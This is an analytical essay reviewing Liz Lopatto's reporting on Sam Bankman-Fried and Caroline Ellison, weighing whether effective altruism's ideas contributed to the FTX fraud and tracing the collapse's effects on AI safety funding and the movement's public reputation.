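With a fair coin and a prize of exactly double, the bet only breaks even. If the world is worth 1 now, it has an equal chance of becoming worth 2 or 0, which averages to 1. Someone who cares only about expected value needs slightly better odds to have a reason to take the bet. On a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of losing it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take that bet repeatedly, with a few caveats.

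One flip at those odds has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2 percent. If the gambler always accepts the next flip, the numbers develop like this:

*Illustration: repeated double-or-nothing flips with a 51 percent chance of winning, starting from a world worth 1*

| Flips | Chance the world survives | Its value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
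| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

The expected value in the last column rises with every flip, so someone who strictly maximizes it never has a reason to stop. But after ten flips, the world survives about once in 840 attempts, and the whole average comes from that case, in which the world is 1,024 times as good.

Many people who use expected value every day would refuse this bet. They might think a second Earth adds less value than the first, or give extra weight to outcomes nobody can recover from. Professional gamblers use the Kelly criterion to decide how much to stake. To make a bankroll grow as fast as possible over many even-money bets, each with a 51 percent chance of winning, a gambler should stake 2 percent of it each time. Cowen's game has the same odds, but the player has to stake everything.

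Lopatto says other people might call expected value cost-benefit analysis, and writes, "It was the math that did him in." She then says the one gambling skill that matters is knowing when to cut your losses. That is sensible advice about Alameda in the summer of 2022, when Bankman-Fried could have let it fail but instead repaid its lenders with customers' money. It doesn't explain what is wrong with the coin flip, where a single loss takes everything.

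Kaplan, whom Lopatto quotes at length, also treated two different calculations as signs of the same gambling nature, and she followed him. In one, Bankman-Fried weighed his gain from a crime against what he would lose if caught, discounted by the probability of getting caught. In the other, the coin flip, he weighed the good of the whole world against its destruction, giving his own interests no special weight. A calculating criminal who cared about nobody else might make the first calculation, but the second makes little sense unless the person at least thinks he cares about others. Deciding whether Bankman-Fried's risks had anything to do with his altruism requires distinguishing the two.

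She also stretched the coin-flip metaphor. When Bankman-Fried said that his 300 former colleagues might still do something great for the world, she took it as a pitch for a second FTX and a promise to do it all again. This was tactless to say at a sentencing, but he was talking about what other people might build while he was in prison. Lopatto added that he was "flipping the coin right now" by appealing. But someone serving 25 years loses very little if an appeal fails, so even a timid defendant would probably have filed one.

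### Arrogance and charity

Near the end of the essay, Lopatto gives her own diagnosis, that Bankman-Fried's arrogance is "of a Shakespearean scale", and lists three forms of it. The first is not dressing up where other people wear suits. The second is paying one of the biggest political bribes in history, by which she presumably means the payment to Chinese officials that Ellison had described in court. He never stood trial for that payment. The third is "determining that you, personally, must have the biggest charitable impact in the ..."

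This is as near as she gets to effective altruism in the essay, and it is a better criticism than "window dressing," her phrase from 2022. Lopatto accepts that Bankman-Fried may have wanted to do good and finds fault with how he wanted it. Effective altruists could accept this criticism too. If what matters is how much good gets done, it shouldn't matter who does it, and a donor who has to be the greatest donor has let vanity affect his judgment. However, earning to give encourages young people to ask how much good they personally can do with a career, which can easily lead to wanting to do more than anyone else. Lopatto doesn't say whether she blames Bankman-Fried or the advice to earn to give.

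The diagnosis also departs from her argument since November 2022 that he wanted risk and found reasons for it afterwards. Now she only half accepts Kaplan's suggestion that he likes the game ("Maybe"). She thinks he may be unable to understand that he lost, because he would have to admit that he is neither as smart nor as good as he believed. This explains his conduct at the hearing rather well, but it is less clear that it explains his conduct in the summer of 2022, since Ellison's seven alternative balance sheets suggest that he understood Alameda's position and wanted to hide it.

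Lopatto closes with the crypto market. People kept telling her that Bankman-Fried was a one-off, but she didn't believe them, because she was watching her third boom and expected another villain. (She says that bitcoin fell 22 percent in a single day when FTX failed, but ForkLog gave that figure for the whole week.) If she is right that the industry will keep producing such people, effective altruism can't be a large part of the explanation. Do Kwon of Terra and Alex Mashinsky of the crypto lender Celsius later pleaded guilty to fraud, and nobody thought of either as an effective altruist.

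### Why Ellison did it

Ellison had pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. Prosecutors praised her cooperation and recommended leniency, and her lawyers and the federal Probation Department proposed no prison time. Lopatto's *Caroline Ellison sentenced to two years in jail* reports that Kaplan gave her 24 months and ordered her, too, to forfeit $11 billion. He said he had never seen a cooperator quite like her in 30 years, but still held her responsible for her part in the fraud. Prosecutors had found no evidence that she enjoyed the money, and she was the only conspirator without a stake in either company.

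In *Why did Caroline Ellison do it?*, Lopatto calls Bankman-Fried's story an obvious one, in which arrogance led to tragedy. Ellison had puzzled her for longer, and she now found Ellison's actions "weirder and perhaps sadder." She begins her explanation by claiming that there was "something culty" about FTX and Alameda. Crypto markets never close, so traders sleep badly, and many, including Ellison, took stimulants such as Adderall. Ellison lived with friends who were also her colleagues, so quitting would have meant leaving nearly everyone she was close to. According to her lawyer, she had had a crush on Bankman-Fried from the beginning. She wrote in her diary that he didn't love her because she wasn't good enough, and that she could become good enough by working harder. She told the court that she had come to put his values and judgment above her own.

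Lopatto then discusses letters to the judge in which friends and family described Ellison as kind, selfless and a perfectionist. She writes that cults attract good and smart people who want to make the world better, and that Ellison already had ties to "something culty — effective altruism," which also claimed to be improving things.

Lopatto's evidence in the paragraphs before this sentence is all about Alameda: the lost sleep, the shared apartment and Caroline Ellison's love for her boss. She says only that effective altruism attracts people who want to improve the world, which is equally true of medical schools. She doesn't describe the movement as having a leader whom members obey or a penalty for leaving.

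She could have made a better case from her own reporting. In early 2023 she had called Jane Street a hotbed of effective altruism, and both Ellison and Bankman-Fried had worked there. If a person's friends, employer and moral vocabulary all come from the same movement, quitting means losing far more than a salary. That would help explain why Ellison stayed, though it doesn't make the movement a cult.

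However, there is also evidence, some of it in the essay, that belonging to the movement didn't stop people from defying Bankman-Fried. Ellison arrived at Alameda in 2018, just after a mass resignation and after lenders had pulled out millions. Lopatto uses this to show that someone else would have left. But many of those who resigned were effective altruists, and they left because they no longer trusted how Bankman-Fried ran the firm.

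### Obedience or persuasion

Lopatto's essay gives two explanations of what Ellison did without separating them. The main one is obedience: "Give Ellison an authority figure, and she will try to please them." That figure was first Bankman-Fried and then the government. The other explanation, which takes up half a sentence, comes from Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried talked her into accepting lies and theft if they served "the greater good."

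If Ellison simply obeyed Bankman-Fried, the ideas of effective altruism hardly matter, because she might have done the same for a charismatic boss with no interest in altruism. But if he persuaded her, he needed premises that she already accepted, and her belief in doing the most good made her easier to persuade than most traders would have been.

Both explanations rest largely on Ellison's word. The persuasion explanation comes from her sworn testimony, which she gave while hoping for a light sentence. Much of the material on obedience comes from her statement at sentencing and from diaries and letters her side submitted to seek leniency, though prosecutors agreed that greed hadn't driven her. Her quick confession fits obedience, as Lopatto says, but it also fits relief at no longer having to lie, or self-interest, since the first important witness to cooperate usually benefits most. Singh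 and Wang also pleaded guilty and testified, and Kaplan later gave them no prison time.

Both explanations could be true, since a wish to please could have made her less inclined to look for flaws in his argument. That is probably the most natural reading of her testimony that she gradually grew comfortable with dishonesty. Lopatto jokes at the end that if this is where being a good girl gets you, she recommends being bad, but that advice only makes sense if the problem was obedience. Someone persuaded that stealing served the greater good would have needed a better answer to the argument.

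### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

Other writers took up the question that Lopatto left after one sentence, and most started with Bankman-Fried's sincerity. The legal scholar Michael Dorf saw him as a sincere altruist who broke the law for his cause. On this view, arrogance isn't needed as a separate motive, because someone who expects to save many lives with the money can talk himself into taking it. The coin-flip testimony supports Dorf, as does Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried's only moral rule was to maximize utility. Easton's figures count against Dorf's view, because so little of the missing customer money had gone to good causes.

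In November 2022, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in an exchange of messages whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed, then added that it wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. He said he'd had to be good at talking about ethics because reputations are made of it. Many readers took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism, which would make Lopatto's phrase "window dressing" accurate.

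But the exchange supports a different reading at least as well. Piper had reminded him of an earlier conversation in which he said that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and he now disowned that answer. He may have been admitting only that he had faked his respect for ordinary rules, while still believing in the greater good. A sincere but crude utilitarian would say the same. He later claimed he had meant the things companies do to look good, which is convenient but not absurd. He was also writing late at night, days after losing everything, to someone he treated as a friend.

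William MacAskill, who had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn to give, wrote on the day of the bankruptcy that effective altruists had stressed honesty and integrity for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he hadn't listened. MacAskill had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right about what the movement's leaders had written. Those writings don't show that the ideas had no effect, though, because a movement can condemn an act while its way of thinking makes some members more likely to commit it.

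In the Vox article on how effective altruism let Bankman-Fried happen, Dylan Matthews blamed the movement's immature culture. This explanation doesn't depend on what Bankman-Fried privately believed. People in a movement can trust a clever young founder too much whether or not he is honest, and FTX's missing board and risk officer look like that kind of mistake. But venture capitalists with no interest in effective altruism made the same mistake with much more money, which is a problem for this explanation. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, denied that the philosophy was at fault. He distinguishes it from what he calls naive instrumentalism, the habit of breaking ordinary rules whenever one's own calculation favors it. People are bad at such calculations, particularly when they stand to gain, so a utilitarian who wants good results should keep to rules against theft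 and fraud.

Chappell's argument is a good defense of the theory, and FTX is a fair example of his point, since the fraud hurt both its victims and the causes it was supposed to fund. His argument is less useful for understanding what happens when thousands of ambitious young people learn the theory and some of them learn it badly. Bankman-Fried's case alone can't show whether that made fraud more likely. Someone would have to compare effective altruists in finance with similar people outside the movement.

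Ellison's testimony is evidence that Bankman-Fried used utilitarian arguments to make fraud acceptable to at least one person who carried it out, but nobody has shown that he would have been honest without them. The arrogance Lopatto attributes to him fits this account better than she suggests, because it takes an arrogant person to trust his own calculations over a rule against stealing.

### The appeal and the pardon campaign

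The Ellison essay is Lopatto's latest known article on the case. Bankman-Fried has lost in court repeatedly since then.

The federal appeals court in Manhattan heard Bankman-Fried's appeal in November 2025. While he waited for a decision, he filed what Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) calls a "do-it-yourself" motion for a new trial, based on three witnesses he described as newly discovered. He then tried to withdraw the motion, saying Judge Kaplan wouldn't be fair. On April 28, 2026, Kaplan refused to let him withdraw it and denied it. ABC News' *Judge denies Sam Bankman-Fried new trial after financial fraud conviction* (2026) quotes Kaplan's finding that none of the witnesses was new. Kaplan also barred him from filing a similar request, according to DL News' *Judge dismisses SBF ‘facts,’ new trial request in scathing order*.

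The appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12 and called the government's evidence "robust." Bankman-Fried had argued that the jury should have heard that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually be repaid in full. The judges answered that prosecutors didn't have to prove he meant anyone to lose money. They held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). The same reasoning leaves little legal room for Dorf's sincere altruist, who commits fraud when he takes deposits for a gamble he honestly believes in, whether or not it succeeds.

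That same week Bankman-Fried applied to the Justice Department for a pardon (Grinstein, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*). On September 10 he asked the Supreme Court to take his case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes two questions in the petition: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a fraud trial of this kind, and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is an unconstitutional "crushing fine." The government's response was due on November 16, and in late October the docket listed no date for the court to decide whether to hear the case.

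Bankman-Fried gave The Economist an interview from Lompoc federal prison in October. *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (McKay, 2026) reports that he still insisted he was innocent, blamed a run on the bank, and called his hope of a pardon an "uphill battle."

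## Effects on the reputation and funding of effective altruism and AI safety

FTX's failure deprived effective altruism, and the AI safety work linked to it, of one of their largest funders, and it associated the movement with a fraud. Lopatto's articles could have added only to the damage to the movement's reputation. The loss of funding is easier to measure, because most funders publish their grants.

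### The Future Fund's grants

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. To test ways of spending money that fast, its staff gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The staff also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 4 percent of them.

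By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the FTX Future Fund's own update (2022). AI accounted for 76 of them, more than any other area, but for only $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Efforts to build up effective altruism received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. Many of the AI grants were small, and some paid a student for a summer of research. Regrantors made 60 of the 76.

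Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the total had reached $160 million by September 1. Some of the biggest grants went to groups close to the people running the fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, and Longview, which advises wealthy donors, received $15 million. Longview listed both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers.

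McAleese (2023), in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated that $32 million of the Future Fund's grants between February and August went to AI safety. By his figures, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $73 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million. The total was about $117 million, including a little double counting, and the Future Fund supplied more than a quarter of it in about six months. McAleese warned that his figure for the Future Fund would be too high if many of its grants went unpaid.

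The FTX Future Fund's five-person team, including Nick Beckstead and Leopold Aschenbrenner, resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, they wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses paying for the grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

Nobody seems to know how much the fund left unpaid. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) cited $160 million in commitments from the fund's website but couldn't establish the fund's total commitments. A New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted said $90 million had been given through the fund, though some of this might have been due in later installments. The two figures probably don't count the same things, so the $70 million difference may not be the amount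 left unpaid. Kahn, for example, listed a $7.5 million pledge to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, but its founder told him that the board had turned the money down after due diligence.

Grantees who had already been paid could also have to return the money, because a bankruptcy estate can demand back donations that could have gone to the failed company's creditors. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post that quotes the court-appointed examiner, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, so the Future Fund's share is unclear. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first, but the post's author also knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters.

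The biggest known repayment came from the two Effective Ventures charities, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the sum as $26,786,503, all that the charities had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's estate also looked into $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*.

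Other funders could replace only part of the loss. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a temporary pause on most new "longtermist" grants, those aimed at humanity's long-run future, which include AI safety. The foundation kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It also invited applications from grantees who had lost Future Fund support. The loss was much larger than $32 million when measured against what people had expected. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts it at several hundred million dollars a year across all the fund's causes. That figure assumes FTX would have stayed rich, but FTX was already short of billions of dollars of customers' money when the fund made most of its grants, so much of the expected money never existed.

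### The Anthropic stake

Bankman-Fried put far more into one AI company than the Future Fund gave to AI safety. FTX and Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic, whose founders were worried about AI risk. In *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), Axios gave Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion and guessed that the stake might sell for well over $2 billion.

That guess seems to assume that FTX still owned the roughly 15 percent of Anthropic that $500 million would have bought at the original price. But Anthropic had since issued new shares to other investors, and FTX's stake had shrunk to 7.84 percent by February 2024, when the estate got permission to sell it, according to Sumability's *FTX Estate Moves to Sell Anthropic Stake, Expects to Repay Customers*. At the $15 billion valuation in that article, the stake was worth about $1.2 billion.

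In March 2024 FTX's estate agreed to sell most of its Anthropic shares to two dozen institutional investors for $884 million. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) reports that the largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. The price was $384 million more than the whole stake had cost, and the estate still had shares left to sell. The proceeds were for FTX's creditors. AI safety groups had no claim on the money, and some were returning donations to the estate.

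### AI safety funding since 2022

Funding for AI safety changed little in the two years after the collapse. According to the 2025 update of McAleese's overview, Open Philanthropy's spending fell to $46 million in 2023 and recovered to about $64 million in 2024. The three surviving funders, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, together gave about $85 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. Newer sources, including a National Science Foundation program and a round of grants from OpenAI, brought McAleese's total for 2024 to $111 million, slightly less than the 2022 total including the Future Fund. The yearly figures are uneven because Open Philanthropy often records multi-year grants in a single year, so its drop in 2023 may have had little to do with FTX.

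AI safety funding then grew very quickly. Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public, regularly updates its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

*AI safety funding in millions of dollars: McAleese's estimates for 2022, Manifund's for 2025 and 2026*

| Funder | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 73 | 409 | 1,000 |
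| FTX Future Fund | 32 | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 35 | 64 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not counted | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | not counted | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not counted | not given | 100 |
| Other funders | not counted | 31 | 134 |
| Total | 117 | 566 | 1,852 |

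On these figures, the field received almost five times as much in 2025 as in 2022, and may receive about sixteen times the 2022 amount in 2026. The true growth is probably smaller, because McAleese counted only the main funders close to effective altruism and only work on risks from advanced AI, while Manifund uses broader criteria and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of grants by November 1, 2026. Still, Coefficient's 2025 giving alone is more than three times the whole field's total for 2022.

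AI safety kept growing after the loss of the Future Fund, but it became more dependent on one donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he funds, supplied 62 percent of the 2022 total and 72 percent of the 2025 total. Moskovitz has also become the second funder of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. If giving in 2026 meets expectations, Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half.

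The scandal may have harmed AI safety's reputation even though funding grew. A few very rich donors supply most of the money, they knew the field well before FTX failed, and AI advanced enormously in those years. Without the scandal, they might have given the same amount or more.

The funding trend for effective altruism as a whole is less clear. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) first concluded that grants had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures from funders missing from the original data.

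### What the public thinks of effective altruism

Kahn found that the Centre for Effective Altruism had already listed "loss of major donors" and "Major PR/reputation loss" as risks in its filings with the British charity regulator. Within days of the bankruptcy, a crisis communications firm was answering Fortune's questions on the Centre's behalf.

The collapse of FTX did not make effective altruism widely known among Americans. The best surveys come from Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement. When a YouGov poll suggested that about a fifth of Americans knew of effective altruism, Rethink's researchers checked whether people could explain the term. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimates that only 3 percent were familiar with it, or about 1 percent on a stricter test. These results roughly matched Rethink's polling from May 2022, before the collapse,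 and from the months up to October 2023, though a change of one percentage point would be hard to detect at such low levels.

Few people who had heard of effective altruism associated it with FTX. In one Rethink survey after the collapse, researchers asked people what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that 13 of the 233 who had encountered the movement referred to FTX or Bankman-Fried. A comment on the same post gives the number as 18, so the share was 6 to 8 percent. The post also states that about 99 percent of people aware of effective altruism didn't mention FTX. This appears to be a mistake, because the 1.1 percent it reports is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom had never heard of the movement.

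Attitudes among people aware of effective altruism stayed positive after the collapse and may have improved. They were much worse among those who also knew about FTX, though that estimate was very uncertain.

Larger surveys later found the same pattern. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 for the first wave of its Pulse project, and about 5,600 between February and April 2025 for the second. In the second wave, 12 percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy," which the researchers had made up. Between 1 and 2 percent showed some real knowledge of effective altruism. Of these, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively, with no reliable change since the first wave.

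Among people who met the strict test of awareness, those who knew of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, and those who didn't rated it 5.6. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .008), but the comparison rests on perhaps a hundred people or fewer. It also can't show that FTX lowered anyone's opinion, because people who follow financial scandals may be more critical in general. And the researchers counted someone as aware of effective altruism if they mentioned its scandals, so the group who knew of FTX may include people who first heard of the movement after those scandals began.

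In 2025, 16 percent of adults recognized FTX's name, down three points from the survey's first wave, and 20 percent recognized Bankman-Fried's. Rethink also gave a short description of effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57 percent liked the idea while 7 percent disliked it. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans. FTX is a poor explanation for this drop, because the drop is recent and occurred among people who hadn't heard of the movement.

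The damage may have been worse inside the movement. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked effective altruists to rate their satisfaction with their community from 1 to 10. The average fell slightly, from 6.99 shortly after FTX's collapse to 6.77 a year later, so satisfaction hadn't recovered once the immediate shock was over.

None of these surveys measured whether FTX changed opinions of AI safety. Someone could dislike effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried and still worry about AI, perhaps without knowing that effective altruism and AI safety were connected.

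### The OpenAI board crisis

The satisfaction survey also came shortly after another crisis. On November 17, 2023, fifteen days after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the dismissal on the movement and its fears about AI.

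This makes it very hard to isolate the effect of the trial. Rethink had planned to compare opinions just before and just after the trial, but anyone it surveyed more than two weeks after the verdict could have been reacting to the events at OpenAI. Both Pulse surveys came later. They asked whether people recognized OpenAI, and 62 percent did in 2025, but most of those people presumably knew it for ChatGPT and didn't know who had once sat on its board.

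For AI safety, the OpenAI board crisis may have mattered more than FTX. Bankman-Fried's fraud was connected to the field through his donations, but after the board crisis, the directors' critics could argue that people worried about AI had nearly destroyed a leading AI company. Reporters who had spent a year covering FTX were also more inclined to see effective altruism behind a boardroom fight, so some of the harm from the crisis in November 2023 may have been a delayed effect of FTX's collapse in November 2022.

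### Lopatto's part

No known study measures how Lopatto's articles affected opinions of effective altruism or AI safety, and no known research on the movement's reputation cites them. The size of The Verge's readership doesn't show their effect either, because someone could read all her trial coverage for the code and the spreadsheets and hardly notice the few lines about effective altruism.

Lopatto's criticism was not distinctive either. When she called the philosophy "window dressing" in November 2022, people with much more standing in the movement were already suggesting something similar, so members inclined to think badly of Bankman-Fried had better sources than The Verge. Moskovitz tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behavior or given him a "convenient rationalization" for it, and that both were bad. A former Alameda employee, commenting under the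 Future Fund team's resignation letter, recalled worrying that Bankman-Fried "just saw doing good as an opportunity to gain power," but advised readers to put hardly any weight on that impression.

Several other journalists and critics examined the movement itself, which Lopatto never did at length. Gideon Lewis-Kraus had profiled MacAskill for The New Yorker in August 2022, before the collapse, and returned in December to ask how far the movement's leaders were complicit. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that several of those leaders, including MacAskill, had heard repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda years before FTX failed. This was new and damaging to the movement, and the forum comments under the resignation letter support part of it. One commenter, whose organization had still accepted Future Fund money, wrote that almost everyone they had asked said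 to assume Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. The commenter added that nobody had expected large-scale fraud.

McBain's essay in the New Statesman is as much about effective altruism's ideas as about Bankman-Fried. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, wrote the critique least concerned with FTX, published in Wired in March 2024, the week Bankman-Fried was sentenced. He argued that effective altruists count the lives their donations save and neglect the harm that aid can do. If he is right, effective altruism would have this problem even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

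These articles gave readers more reason to change their minds about effective altruism than Lopatto's coverage, which mostly conveyed an attitude toward it. If press coverage did lasting harm to the movement, Time's report is a more likely cause than her remark that it was "culty." But there is no known measurement of the effect of either, and a memorable insult like hers could have reached more people than the investigation.

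The surveys suggest a rough limit on Lopatto's effect among the general public. Few Americans can explain effective altruism, and few of those who had encountered it brought up FTX when asked. Any effect she had would be limited to that small group and shared with everyone else who covered the story. The surveys are less useful for judging her effect on the people whose opinions matter most to the movement, such as young engineers choosing a career or congressional staff working on AI, because a sample of 5,600 adults would include very few of them. They are also the kind of people who might read The Verge.
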